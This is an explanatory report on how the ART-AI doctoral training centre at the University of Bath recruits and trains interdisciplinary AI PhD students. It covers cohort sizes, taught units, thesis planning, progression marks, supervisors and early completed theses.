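# How the ART-AI centre at the University of Bath trains PhD students in AI across disciplines

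## The centre and the students it recruited

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, or ART-AI, is a PhD programme in artificial intelligence at the University of Bath in England. It takes in graduates from computing, engineering and the social sciences, teaches them together for a year, and then supervises each of them through three years of research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that funds research in British universities, gave it a £6.9 million grant. According to ART-AI (2020), the centre began in April 2019 and its first students started that September. Most of the information about those students comes from the centre or the university, so it is less reliable on the quality of the students or the training than on names and dates.

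### What a Centre for Doctoral Training is

A traditional British PhD is fairly solitary. The student agrees a topic with one or two supervisors and starts on it almost immediately, and contact with other students depends on the department. In a Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT), each student still has a supervisor and writes a thesis, but one grant funds the whole programme, and the students who enter in the same year, called a cohort, do part of their training together. Geospatial AI CDT's *What is a CDT?* says that the grant typically lasts nine years and that the centre should recruit at least 10 students a year on four-year studentships (scholarships that cover fees and living costs). ART-AI offers an integrated PhD, in which the first year is taught and leads to a separate degree, the Master of Research (MRes).

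The University of Bath (2019) announced ART-AI on 21 February 2019 as one of 16 new CDTs in AI at 14 universities. UKRI contributed £100 million, the universities £23 million, and outside partners £78 million in cash or in kind. UKRI expected the 16 centres to train around 1,000 students over eight years. The public case for the money was mainly economic. Mark Walport, then UKRI's chief executive, said that to keep its lead in AI the country would need "a new generation of researchers, business leaders and entrepreneurs". Greg Clark, the business secretary, presented the centres as part of the government's industrial strategy.

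Most of the 16 centres focused on either a field of application, such as healthcare, music or environmental risk, or a branch of AI, such as language processing. ART-AI focused on how people should build, use and govern AI, which made it most similar to the centre for Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London. In a submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, Bath's computer scientists later attributed their success to their existing expertise in AI ethics and the growth of their AI group from the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff to 8.

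Eamonn O'Neill, the centre's director and then also head of computer science, summed up the aim as training "specialists with perspectives". AI specialists would deepen their knowledge of AI while learning to consider the ethics of its use. Engineers would learn about AI and its applications, and social scientists and policy experts would learn enough about AI to assess its effects and advise governments, regulators and companies. Bath promised to train at least 60 such specialists. The grant works out at £115,000 per student for 60 students, slightly more than the average of about £100,000 across the whole funding round.

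### How the centre chose applicants

In spring 2019 the centre advertised at least 10 fully funded places a year for five years in the Association for Logic Programming's *PhD positions in Bath (UK)* (2019). Applicants needed an upper second-class degree or a master's in computer science, engineering, social sciences, policy research or psychology. They also needed some mathematics, either a university course or a grade B at A-level, the British school-leaving exam. On paper, these requirements were low for a PhD in AI, and a sociologist with a decent school record in maths could meet them.

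Candidates normally picked a research project that the centre had advertised and wrote a proposal for it, as ART-AI (2022) explained to applicants after a recruitment webinar in March 2022. The proposal showed that the candidate had understood and thought about the work. Candidates could express interest in several projects on a single form, or propose something related, but a proposal that matched the project directly gave them an advantage. The centre did not hold students to their proposals afterwards. It set no fixed deadline, assessed applications as they came in, made offers from January, and stopped taking applications when it had filled its places.

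None of these steps reserved places for a discipline, so the mix in any year would have depended a good deal on which projects were on offer. Project adverts could also set higher standards than the centre did. Bath's advert for one first-round project, on the PhD vacancy website FindAPhD, included a strong maths background and programming experience among the desirable qualities. A social scientist who met the centre's entry rule might well have struggled to get a place on that project.

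British students could expect four years of funding for fees and living costs. One project on FindAPhD, open only to UK students, offered £15,285 a year at the 2020/21 rate, plus £1,000 a year towards training. In 2019 the centre welcomed UK and EU graduates and offered funding to others only in exceptional cases, but by 2022 its scholarships covered the full international fee.

### The size of each cohort

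The centre has announced the size of only some of its intakes. In the table below, the third column gives the centre's figures, or numbers inferred from them, and the fourth gives the number of names on *Our Students*, ART-AI's online list.

| Cohort | Entry year | Size by the centre's figures | Names on the student list | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 9 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 2020 | 16 or 17 (inferred) | 14 | – |
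| 3 | 2021 | 18 | 16 | over 250 |
| 4 | 2022 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 5 | 2023 | 15 | 13 | – |
| Later entrants | 2024 | – | 6 | – |
| Later entrants | 2025 | – | 7 | – |

The figure of nine students for cohort 1 comes from ART-AI (2022), where O'Neill mentioned that six of the nine had been on placement. The student list has ten names for the same year, so one person may have left by then or joined the group from elsewhere. ART-AI (2021) counted 44 students across three cohorts. Subtracting the 18 newest leaves 26 in the first two, so cohort 2 had 16 or 17 students, depending on whether cohort 1 had ten or nine.

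The running totals do not quite add up either. Adding eight students in 2022 to the previous total of 44 should have given 52, but ART-AI (2022) reported 51. A single departure would explain the difference. ART-AI (2023) then added 15 students and reported a total of 66, but the student list has 61 names for the same five years. Withdrawals might explain this gap, though the centre gives no reason for it.

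On either count Bath passed its target of 60. It did not recruit 10 students every year, though. Cohort 4 had only eight, in the same autumn that the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2022) welcomed 14 at King's and Imperial. The only application figure comes from the best year, when ART-AI (2021) received over 250 applications for what became 18 places, about 14 for each. O'Neill took this to mean that the intake was "the best of the best". For comparison, the University of Glasgow's *The SOCIAL AI CDT began 2022 with its fourth, student cohort recruitment* (2022) reported over 135 applications, that centre's highest number so far. Demand for ART-AI therefore looks strong, at least in 2021. But we can't tell from the total how many applicants met the entry rule, or how many came from outside computing, which is the number relevant to the centre's purpose.

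### How far recruitment reached beyond computing

The student list gives research topics but not first degrees, so the topics are only a rough guide to the students' disciplines. The next table sorts all 74 students into three groups by research title. The first group covers AI methods and computing, such as reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), language processing and animation. The second covers applications in engineering, health and natural science, and the third covers studies of people, institutions, markets and policy.

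| Entry year | AI methods and computing | Engineering, health and science | People, society and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2019–2023 together | 21 | 28 | 12 |
| 2024 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Some of these placings are debatable. The third group includes a project on asset pricing and one on algorithmic auditing. Moving both out would cut its total for the first five years from 12 to 10, but would not change the broad pattern. Two-thirds of the UKRI-funded students on the list worked on something other than computing for its own sake, so recruitment reached well outside the field. It reached much further into engineering and the sciences than into the social sciences, which supplied about a fifth of the topics. That share fell from six of the 24 students listed for the first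 two cohorts to one of 13 in 2023, who studied which explanations of AI systems people prefer.

Catriona Gray, in cohort 1, is the clearest example of the kind of student Bath had advertised for. ART-AI's *Catriona Gray* places Gray's work between sociology, politics and law, with a thesis on how institutions adopt and regulate AI that depends on data. E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists Gray's degrees in law, sociology and forced migration studies. Others in the early cohorts studied regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let firms test a product under a regulator's supervision), the effects of AI on the workforce, and help for victims of sexual exploitation in Southeast Asia.

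In the technical half of the list, students' topics seem to match their backgrounds, though this need not always hold, since a physicist may write on policy. ART-AI's *Dan Beechey* lists degrees in mathematics and data science for a student who works on explaining reinforcement learning. ART-AI's *James Elson* lists a degree in computer science for a student who entered in the same year to work on a related problem, and ART-AI's *Scarllette Ellis* lists one in computer science with mathematics for a 2023 entrant. All three students took these degrees at Bath. Three profiles are far too few to show that the centre recruited heavily from its own university, but they suggest that students with varied topics may still have similar backgrounds.

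O'Neill wrote in ART-AI (2023) that the centre had "maintained a high level of diversity" among its students over five entry years. He gave no figures, and the centre uses "diversity" to cover people's origins as well as their disciplines. For disciplines alone, the list of topics supports his claim better for the first two cohorts than for the fifth.

### The students who came after the final cohort

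When O'Neill called the 2023 entrants "our final cohort" in ART-AI (2024), he meant the last cohort funded by the centre's UKRI grant. A year earlier he had described the same intake as the last "of the five funded by UKRI", and the original advert had promised five years of places. The centre has continued to add students with other funding, and its student list has six people under 2024 and seven under 2025.

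The funder can be identified for one of the thirteen. Harvey Ayling entered in 2025, and the University of Bath's *Harvey Ayling* lists a Teaching Assistant PhD Scholarship in the Department of Computer Science. The others may have different arrangements. UKRI's *Annual Monitoring Survey for 2018 CDTs* separates students funded by the grant from "aligned/incorporated" students, the standard UKRI terms for the rest. In its survey of newer centres, UKRI treats incorporated students as full members of a cohort, whoever pays for them. Aligned students are more loosely attached.

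It is less clear whether the later entrants take the taught year. O'Neill wrote in 2024 that the 2023 entrants had just completed it. Ayling's entry at the university lists a Doctor of Philosophy in computer science and doesn't mention the MRes, which suggests an ordinary PhD but doesn't prove it. If the newer students skip the taught year, they share in ART-AI's events and community but miss the part of the programme meant to give specialists their perspectives.

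Their topics suggest the same. Several concern brain-computer interfaces or rehabilitation robots, others concern the mathematics and energy use of deep learning, and none is in social science or policy. Ayling has a degree in computer science and AI, according to ART-AI's *Harvey Ayling*. Lucy Bilsborrow, another 2025 entrant, has one in mechanical and electrical engineering, according to ART-AI's *Lucy Bilsborrow*. Computing and engineering departments may now be paying for the places, which would explain the pattern, but this is a guess because the funding of twelve students is unknown.

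Other centres have continued in similar ways. The University of Liverpool's *Meet the CDT students* describes a CDT that stopped recruiting cohorts after five intakes totalling 55 students but still hosts seven aligned students. Queen Mary University of London's AIM CDT, the AI and music centre from the same 2019 round, lists a "Sixth+ Cohort" for 2024 and 2025.

Bath had a chance at a successor grant when UKRI opened a second AI round, worth £117 million, for centres that would take their first students in 2024–25. UKRI (2023) named the 12 winners on the eve of that autumn's AI Safety Summit. ART-AI seems to have been running without such an award. It took six new students in 2024, well short of the 10 a year that a funded centre should recruit, and the University of Bath's *Shaping the future of AI* credits only one UKRI grant. In spring 2026 Bath was looking for a part-time manager to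 share the running of the centre for about 22 months, and the University of Bath's *Centre Manager CDT (SS13533)* listed seeking additional funding among the duties. That post would last until roughly early 2028, a few months after the 2023 entrants' four years of funding end.

### What holds the cohorts together

A CDT is meant to offer more than scholarships, partly through the help students give one another. At ART-AI this starts with an induction week in late September. The plan was much the same in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Peer mentors from earlier years showed the new students round the campus, all the cohorts met for a group session, and older students ran a class on mapping research and finding collaborators. Tory Frame and Andy Evans, both from cohort 2, taught that class in 2021. Frame works on improving sleep with AI and Evans on AI and the workforce, so the new students heard about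 collaboration from people in quite different fields.

Cohort 2 had fewer chances to meet the others face to face because the centre had moved all its training and events online in March 2020. The cohort still had a full welcome week that autumn, with talks by the centre's directors, a session on public engagement with Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, and the first seminar of the year. The only in-person meeting that ART-AI (2020) mentions was a socially distanced lunch and campus tour with some of the first cohort. After that, there were no in-person events until the summer of 2021. By the count above, the 2020 group had the largest share of social topics of any year, so it perhaps had the most to gain from mixing.

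Students organised some of the centre's events themselves. Jack R. Saunders, of cohort 1, was the lead organiser of student conferences in September 2020 and 2021. The bigger events now bring in people from outside the centre. In the summer of 2026, ART-AI held its sixth writing retreat, a three-day residential in Somerset with time set aside to draft papers and thesis chapters. It invited other computer science students and members of Bath's cyber security centre (ART-AI, 2026).

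In October 2025 ART-AI ran a larger event, a two-day conference with the AI centres at Exeter and King's. ART-AI's *The 2025 UKRI Inter AI CDT Conference* (2025) reports over 120 people and more than 40 student posters. In one session, Ben Rogers, who applies neural networks to materials, and Joshua Tenn, who studies how people take advice from AI, put participants into interdisciplinary teams to devise a product that uses AI and make a poster about it. Another session was about friction in such teams. Technical researchers may value an advance in method that has no application yet, while social scientists may care first about AI's effects on society, and each side can fail to see why the other's work is good research.

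The centre's evidence that these events help is positive but limited. It quotes participants who found the retreat "incredibly nourishing" and enjoyed the number of student-led sessions at the conference, but the centre chose the quotations itself. UKRI also surveys its centres every year. The recruitment section collects the numbers of applications, interviews, offers and acceptances, along with diversity statistics, so ART-AI should have the application figures missing from the first table. These numbers cannot show whether the cohort made a difference. To find that out, someone independent would have to compare ART-AI's students with similar PhD students who worked under a supervisor alone, and follow both groups through to their theses and first jobs.

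## The taught first year

Bath's course catalogue is a good guide to what ART-AI's students had to take and could take in their first year, but it doesn't record which options they chose.

### How the year adds up

The year is worth 90 credits, with 60 for taught units and 30 for the thesis formulation report, the research plan that ends the year. Each unit is worth 6 credits, so students take ten, five in each semester. A unit takes about 120 hours, including reading and coursework, so all ten take about 1,200. The University of Bath's *Programmes Handbook 2020-21* (2020) divides the teaching year into two 14-week semesters, which works out to about 43 hours a week. At the same 20 hours per credit, the report adds about 600 hours.

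ART-AI asks students to choose specialist units in a "home discipline", which can be computing, engineering or the social sciences, and introductory units in the other two. According to the handbook, the home discipline depends on the student's background, skills and research interests, so it need not be the subject of their first degree.

The University of Bath's *TSCM-AFM51* (2023), the catalogue entry for the full-time MRes in 2023/24, requires one unit from each discipline in each semester, which accounts for six of the ten units. Three more are compulsory for everyone, and students choose between mathematics and statistics for the tenth.

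The catalogue doesn't label options as specialist or introductory. Principles of Programming begins with basic concepts (University of Bath, *CM50258*, 2023), but it is listed at master's level, the same as Robotics Software (University of Bath, *EE50237*, 2023). Students therefore get specialist training only if they choose the harder units in their home discipline, if there are any.

### The optional units

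These were the options for full-time students in 2023/24, when cohort 5 took the year.

| Discipline | Semester 1 | Semester 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Principles of Programming; Machine Learning 1 | Artificial Intelligence; Machine Learning 2; Bayesian Machine Learning; Reinforcement Learning |
| Engineering | Embedded Systems Design; Autonomous Systems Engineering; Robotic Platform Engineering; Robotics Software; Advanced Control; System Modelling and Simulation; Robotics Engineering | Electronic Communication Systems; Autonomous Systems Navigation, Guidance and Communications |
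| Social sciences | Principles and Skills of Social Research; Experimental and Quasi-experimental Quantitative Methods (AQM 1); AI as Social and Political Practice | Advanced Modelling Techniques (AQM 2); Knowledge, Data, and Our Digital Social World |

The list had changed a little since 2021/22, when the University of Bath's *TSCM-AFM51* (2021) listed a computing unit called Intelligent Agents and Statistics for Data Science was compulsory. By 2022/23, Intelligent Agents was gone and students could take Mathematics for Artificial Intelligence instead of statistics, according to the University of Bath's *TSCM-AFM52* (2022), the entry for an MSc that students may receive if they don't meet the MRes requirements.

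A more important change in the same entry concerns substitutions. In 2021/22 the Director of Studies, the academic in charge of the taught programme, could let a student replace one optional unit per semester with another approved unit. From 2022/23 the limit was two.

Engineering students lost the most choice. The University of Bath's *TSCM-AFM51* (2019) lists 16 engineering options over the year for the first cohort. *TSCM-AFM51* (2020) lists nine for the second, and the number then stayed the same. Most of the dropped units covered circuits and electronic design, so their loss probably mattered little to students who wanted robotics or control. Computing options fell from eight in 2019/20 to six in 2022/23, while the social sciences had the same five throughout.

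Part-time students had a different list of units, and its credits don't add up. The University of Bath's *RSCM-APM51* (2023), the part-time PhD entry for 2023/24, gives a total of 60 taught credits but has room for only nine units, or 54 credits. The missing unit is the AI Challenge, the group project described below. The part-time entries for 2021/22 and 2022/23 have the same gap. The University of Bath's *CM50304* (2020) lists the AI Challenge as compulsory for the full-time PhD, so the gap doesn't affect full-time students. Perhaps a one-semester project is hard to fit into part-time study, but the catalogue doesn't explain the omission or show where else the six credits would come from.

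### What two students would take

The table follows the 2023/24 catalogue, before any substitutions, for two hypothetical students who entered in 2023. One has a computing degree and the other a policy degree, and each kept that subject as their home discipline.

| Part of the year | Computing graduate | Policy graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Semester 1, shared | Humans and Intelligent Machines | Humans and Intelligent Machines |
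| Semester 1, maths or statistics | Mathematics for Artificial Intelligence | Statistics for Data Science |
| Semester 1, computing | Machine Learning 1 | Principles of Programming |
| Semester 1, engineering | Robotics Software | System Modelling and Simulation |
| Semester 1, social sciences | AI as Social and Political Practice | AQM 1 |
| Semester 2, shared | AI Challenge; Interdisciplinary Research Preparation | AI Challenge; Interdisciplinary Research Preparation |
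| Semester 2, computing | Reinforcement Learning | Artificial Intelligence |
| Semester 2, engineering | Autonomous Systems Navigation, Guidance and Communications | Autonomous Systems Navigation, Guidance and Communications |
| Semester 2, social sciences | Knowledge, Data, and Our Digital Social World | AQM 2 |

Each student takes two units in the home discipline, which is 12 credits out of 60 or about 240 hours, and the same amount in each of the others. That is not much depth, since a conventional master's degree in one subject would spend most of its taught credits on that subject. Prospects' *Accountable, Responsible and Transparent Artificial Intelligence*, a course listing on a graduate careers website, nevertheless promises "deep training in one discipline".

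The count overstates how much is new to a computing graduate. Mathematics for Artificial Intelligence supports the work on machine learning (programs that learn from data), and Robotics Software is engineering that a programmer can follow. Only the two social science units are really unfamiliar, and they are demanding. In AI as Social and Political Practice, students spend the first eight weeks on subjects such as automation, digital citizenship and what the catalogue calls "algorithmic rule". They then present cases, which might include courts, migration or drones. According to the University of Bath's *SP50339* (2023), the presentation counts for 30% of the mark and an essay for 70%.

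The second social science unit is a fortnightly seminar on how societies produce knowledge and statistics. According to the University of Bath's *SP50340* (2023), students take turns to prepare a class, each writing a 1,000-word commentary for the others to discuss, and an essay makes up 55% of the mark. This may be a computing graduate's first essay since school. Together, the two units give students a serious introduction to the politics of AI, with some 240 hours of reading and argument.

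The year is harder for the policy graduate. Two of the three disciplines are technical, so four units are in unfamiliar subjects, twice as many as for the computing graduate. In the first semester this student learns to program while also taking an engineering unit, and no engineering unit appears from its title to be for beginners. In social science, their own discipline, AQM 1 and AQM 2 offer the most advanced training in research methods, but taking both fills the two social science places and leaves no room for the two units about AI and society, which the computing graduate takes.

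Substitutions could solve this problem if the Director of Studies agreed. The policy graduate could replace the semester 1 engineering unit with AI as Social and Political Practice, and the semester 2 computing unit with Knowledge, Data, and Our Digital Social World. They would then take four units (24 credits) in their home discipline and one each in computing and engineering. The computing graduate could replace the semester 2 engineering unit with Bayesian Machine Learning. In semester 1, the only other computing option is Principles of Programming, so a useful substitute would have to come from outside the list.

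A student can take at most four units in the home discipline while still studying both of the others. The old limit of one substitution per semester already allowed this. Two substitutions per semester would let a student take six home units and none elsewhere, but that would break the centre's own rule, so the Director presumably would not approve it. Students can therefore arrange moderate depth in the taught year, but its standard pattern is for breadth. Most of their depth has to come from an earlier degree and from their research.

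### Humans and Intelligent Machines

All full-time students take three taught units together, worth 18 credits. The only one in the first semester, Humans and Intelligent Machines, is older than the centre. In autumn 2018, a year before ART-AI's first students arrived, it was a new course on Bath's MSc in Autonomous Systems, led by Eamonn O'Neill, who taught it with Bryson and Wenbin Li (Bryson, 2018, *Teaching*).

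The unit deals with how people interact with robots and other intelligent systems. Its aims include teaching students to design, build and evaluate such systems, making them aware of the ethical problems, and giving them some research experience. The University of Bath's *CM50272* (2023) lists topics for 2023/24 including the nature of machine intelligence, robots for old, young or disabled people, the safety of intelligent machines, and cyborgs. Coursework counts for the whole mark. Students practise academic writing and analysing papers critically, both useful for planning a thesis.

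ART-AI's first cohort took the unit in autumn 2019 with three lecturers. Bryson (2019), in *Joanna Bryson's Home Page for CM50272*, lists six lectures given between 8 and 23 October:

- What is AI? Can it be accountable?
- What is machine bias? Can and should it be avoided?
- Anthropomorphism: can and should robots be people?
- Anthropomorphism and employment: social places for people and robots
- The political economy of intelligent technology
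- Global, local, and national regulation: what are countries for?

These lectures suited a centre concerned with accountability well. A student with no background in politics would have gone from the definition of AI to its regulation in just over two weeks. The catalogue's example topics for 2023/24 don't include political economy or regulation, though lecturers may still have covered both.

In 2023/24 the unit was also compulsory for Bath's MSc in Machine Learning and Autonomous Systems and optional for final-year students on an undergraduate master's in computer science and AI, so the social scientists in an ART-AI cohort would have sat among many computing students from other degrees. The catalogue lists the other two shared units only for ART-AI's own degrees, which means 12 of the 60 taught credits are for the cohort alone.

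### Interdisciplinary Research Preparation

In the second semester students learn to plan an interdisciplinary project. They practise finding and judging research papers, and receive training in data management, public engagement and responsible innovation, which means thinking about the effects of a technology while developing it. By the end of the semester they should have chosen a topic for the thesis formulation report.

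In 2023/24 a project proposal counted for 70% of the mark and presentations for 30%, according to the University of Bath's *CM50306* (2023). The proposal contains an overview of the idea, an initial literature survey, a plan for handling data and an ethics checklist. Students present the idea in several ways to different audiences. Presenting may be the most useful part for a mixed cohort, because engineers have to explain their projects to people who don't share their assumptions about what makes a good project.

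### The AI Challenge

The AI Challenge is the unit in which students from different disciplines have to produce something together, working in mixed groups on a problem devised with an outside partner such as a company, charity or public body. According to the University of Bath's *CM50304* (2022), which covers 2022/23, partners give guest lectures on problems they face and develop responses with students. Each team then takes one problem, reads the relevant research, and specifies, designs and builds a prototype. It then assesses how well the prototype addresses concerns about accountability, responsibility and transparency.

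Students also study teamwork and the different meanings that scientists and social scientists give to "accountable", "responsible" and "transparent". A computer scientist may call a system transparent if its workings are open to inspection, while a lawyer may want reasons that an affected person can understand and challenge. A team that hadn't noticed this difference could build a prototype that only some of its members considered transparent.

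In 2020/21 a group project made up the entire mark. The 2022/23 entry lists only coursework, again for 100%. A group mark gives students a reason to cooperate, but it can't show whether the engineer learned any social science or the policy graduate any engineering, because a team can do well by giving each member the part they already know. Cohort 2 had the further difficulty that much of its first year was online, so its students probably did most of their group work remotely.

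*AI Challenge* (Tilley, 2021) briefly describes three projects. Tilley took the unit in 2021/22 and worked on an augmented reality device, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the world. The device displayed speech as subtitles and alerted the wearer to where a sound was coming from. Tilley received a mark of 81%. Tilley doesn't name a partner or say what happened to the device, so it's hard to tell how much the outside problem shaped the project.

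Tilley then helped to teach the unit for two years as its "prototype engineering consultant". In 2022/23 one group designed a system to warn and advise people in hazardous environments, and another worked on a generative model that would design jewellery while taking account of bias. In 2023/24 Tilley supervised three groups, which needed little help.

The mix of disciplines in those later groups matters more than their independence, and the unit relies on recruitment for that mix. Cohort 4 had two students with social or policy topics, enough for one in each group. Cohort 5 seems to have had only one, so at least two of Tilley's three groups in 2023/24 probably had nobody working on such a topic.

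### A different arrangement in London

Students at the Safe and Trusted AI centre at King's and Imperial train alongside an individual PhD project rather than starting with a taught degree, according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence's *PhD programme*. They have technical classes, courses on the philosophy and ethics of AI, seminars, a hackathon and a group project with industrial partners. Prospects lists the London PhD as 48 months full time, the same as Bath's.

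Bath's arrangement leaves students three years for their PhD research, whereas those in London can start theirs in their first year. Bath students lose less than a full year of research time, because the thesis formulation report and Interdisciplinary Research Preparation, worth 36 credits together, go towards planning their own projects. The remaining 54 credits amount to about 25 weeks of full-time work. Students also have to choose these units before they know exactly what their research will require, and they may have forgotten some of the material by the time they need it.

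In return, Bath's students have protected time to learn an unfamiliar subject, with coursework and marks to make sure they do it. They also gain some knowledge of the other disciplines before they settle on a research question, so it can still influence their choice. In London a student can take a course when the project needs it and use it immediately. But students have to fit the training around the thesis, and a busy one might well do the minimum. The London centre doesn't give the hours for each activity, so it isn't possible to compare the total amount of training.

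The difference in timing is also smaller than it first appears. Bath's 2020/21 handbook included plans for workshops and short courses in the three research years, with training in public engagement and entrepreneurship. London's group project shows that a centre can have students work on partners' problems without a taught year first.

The difference probably comes partly from whom each centre teaches. London concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit rules and logic so that people can check a system's reasoning. Most of its students presumably need a technical background from the start. The computing graduate in the example above might do just as well in London and would have more time for research. The policy graduate would have to learn programming and a good deal of logic while working on a thesis, so Bath's taught year seems worth the delay for that student.

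## The thesis plan and the supervisors

After the taught units, students spend the rest of the first year on the thesis formulation report, their plan for the PhD. Whether they can go on to do the research depends on their mark for the report.

### Finding a question and a team

A student can take up a question that an outside partner presents at an AI Challenge Day or propose their own. According to the University of Bath's *CM50305* (2020), the catalogue entry for the report, the question should normally matter outside academia and have implications that cross disciplines. These conditions are not very demanding. A student could meet both without any social science by looking for a better way to control an artificial hand, which matters to the people who wear one and involves both engineering and computing.

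Some students had a question long before this stage because they had applied for an advertised project. George Fletcher joined the first cohort with a maths degree from Oxford. During the taught year, Fletcher told CAMERA, Bath's research centre for motion capture and animation, about plans to continue with the project from the application, which was on creating video game characters. ART-AI's student list still gives Fletcher's topic as character creation. For students like Fletcher, the first year probably refined a question they already had.

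Before starting the report, the student has to put together an interdisciplinary supervisory team, which then monitors the work. Marina De Vos, the director of training, oversees this. The catalogue doesn't define "interdisciplinary", so a chemist and a computer scientist would presumably qualify.

Until then, under the University of Bath's 2020–21 handbook, each student has a first-year supervisor who is also their personal tutor, the person who directs them to help with money, health or other problems. This is convenient, but a student who wanted to abandon a topic might find it awkward to raise this with the tutor supervising it.

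The university formally appoints the supervisory team only after the student has qualified for the PhD stage, so there is some room to change the team after the report. The student also submits a form describing the project and begins as a probationary candidate.

### What goes into the report

The student starts by talking to people who know the problem, to work out which parts a PhD could deal with. If a partner is involved, this may include visits. The student then reads the relevant research and tries existing methods on a small part of the problem, perhaps with a prototype or a pilot study. If the methods fall short, the plan should include ways to extend them, but the student doesn't have to solve the problem at this stage.

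The finished report contains the background, a literature review, and a discussion of the project's likely effects on research and the wider world. It can also include early results. The student adds a data management plan, covering what the project will use or produce, and an ethics checklist, with a committee's approval if the project needs it. The ethics check would involve more work for a student planning experiments on people than for one testing programs in a simulation.

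This work is allotted 600 hours, or about 14 weeks at the pace of the taught semesters. In 2020/21 the written report counted for 80% of the mark and an oral examination for 20%. The University of Bath's *CM50305* (2021) lists the same weights for the following year.

Bath had already used this kind of report in SAMBa, its doctoral training centre in statistical applied mathematics. The University of Bath's *MA50248* (2022), the entry for SAMBa's version, lists the same 30 credits and 600 hours, and many of its sentences match those in ART-AI's entry almost word for word. SAMBa's students typically get their problems from an Integrative Think Tank, the event that corresponds to ART-AI's AI Challenge Day. Since SAMBa is the older centre, ART-AI probably adapted the design from SAMBa.

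ART-AI's main additions were the interdisciplinary question and team, the data plan and the ethics check. These suit a centre whose students may interview people or handle medical records. But the basic procedure came from a centre where everyone works in mathematics, and ART-AI's entry gives little guidance on how a student should combine methods such as interviews and machine learning.

### The marks students need

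Under the handbook's rules, a student needed an average of at least 60% in the taught units and then at least 60% for the report to continue to the PhD. The normal pass mark for a unit was 40%, so a student could pass every unit and still have to leave.

| Taught average | Report mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 60% or more | MRes, then the PhD stage |
| 60% or more | 40% to below 60% | MRes, but no PhD stage |
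| 50% to below 60% | – | Transfer to the dissertation stage of an MSc |
| Below 50% | – | Possible postgraduate diploma or certificate |

The MSc, diploma and certificate are exit awards, so students can't apply for them but may receive one if they miss the MRes requirements. The rules on failed units also apply, so a good average doesn't guarantee progress.

The 60% mark for the report left little room for mistakes. A student who scored between 35% and 39% could ask to resubmit, but the university capped resubmitted work at 40%, which could be enough for the MRes but not for the PhD place. Work handed in up to five working days late without an extension could also earn no more than the pass mark of 40%. With that mark for the written part, even a perfect oral would give a total of only 52%.

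In other ways ART-AI was more forgiving than SAMBa. A student with 55% for the written report and 80% for the oral would get a total of 60% at ART-AI, just enough to meet the requirement. The same student would have missed SAMBa's requirement in 2022/23, when it gave the written part 90% of the weight and required 60% in each part. ART-AI's rule gives more credit to students who can explain and defend a project in person, which is useful in a centre where supervisors come from different fields.

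Students who missed these marks could account for some of the gaps in the cohort totals, but withdrawals for any other reason would leave the same gaps.

### Using the report in the thesis

Students may not resubmit the report's data and results as part of the PhD thesis, though they may cite the report. The handbook doesn't give a reason, but presumably it is that the report already counts towards the MRes, and universities don't normally give credit for the same work twice.

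The rule does not fit well with the catalogue's expectation that students will carry out the project they have planned. A student who tested an idea on 50 volunteers could cite the results and use them to design a larger experiment, but would need new data for the thesis. This gives students a reason to save their best work for later, but they also need 60% to stay, and strong early results would help them get it.

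The two stages can be closely connected, as they were for Dan Beechey. Beechey's CV lists a 2022 MRes dissertation called *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* and a 2023 conference paper with the same title. Beechey's PhD was also on explaining reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the shared title how much of the paper was in the dissertation, or how the thesis dealt with any overlap.

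### Who supervises

In 2020 the centre had six theme leads, two academics for each of its three areas of work. Özgür Şimşek and Julian Padget were computer scientists. Alan Hunter, who works on sonar, and Peter Wilson were engineers. Emma Carmel came from social policy and Hugh Lauder from the Department of Education. By 2026 Ben Metcalfe, of Electronic and Electrical Engineering, and Charles Larkin, of the Institute for Policy Research, had replaced Wilson and Lauder, so each area still had two leads.

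The supervisors as a whole are less evenly spread. ART-AI's *Our Staff* lists 57 academics who supervise or are available to supervise, including the directors and theme leads. Sorted by department, or by research where the list gives no department, they divide as follows.

| Field | Supervisors |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 18 |
| Engineering | 11 |
| Psychology | 10 |
| Mathematics, natural science and health | 9 |
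| Social science, policy, economics and management | 9 |

A third of the supervisors are social scientists if psychology counts as a social science. Without psychology, the share is under a sixth, or nine people, including an economist who works on algorithms and a specialist in vehicle routing. A student who wants a supervisor for research on the politics of AI therefore has far fewer people to ask than one who wants a second technical opinion. The list of supervisors includes several people now based elsewhere and doesn't show how many students each person supervises.

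### Four completed theses

Students submitted the first theses in 2023–24. By the summer of 2026, at least 19 students had earned PhDs, based on the names in two ART-AI announcements. Eight were from cohort 1, seven from cohort 2 and four from cohort 3. The degree is meant to take four years, but the award comes some time after a student submits. Jack McKinlay and Joshua Tenn received theirs a little under five years after they started, and Andy Evans after almost exactly five.

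Evans's thesis is the clearest case of social science research with a technical supervisor. Lauder supervised it with Linda Newnes, a professor of mechanical engineering who studies the design and lifetime value of products. Evans had a degree in electrical engineering and had worked in telecoms for 30 years. Evans originally planned to study the skills people would need in workplaces that use AI, according to ART-AI's *Andy Evans*.

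The question changed, and in *How AI impacts the workforce* Evans asked why some organisations automate a task while others leave much the same task to people. Evans interviewed people in healthcare, law, logistics, manufacturing and government about where they had and hadn't adopted AI, and identified three conditions for adopting it from their answers. There has to be economic pressure to look for a technical solution, and a bottleneck caused by the limits of human workers. Most importantly, AI has to be able to do the job reliably in that setting, given the available data, the uncertainty of the task and the acceptable level of risk.

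Forecasts based only on the type of task would therefore often be wrong, because the setting matters more. This explanation is plausible and connects Lauder's interest in work and skills with the practical questions an engineer would ask. But it is a framework built from interviews, and someone would still have to test whether it predicts which new projects succeed. In its notice about recent graduates, ART-AI still described the research as a study of future skills, although the research question had changed.

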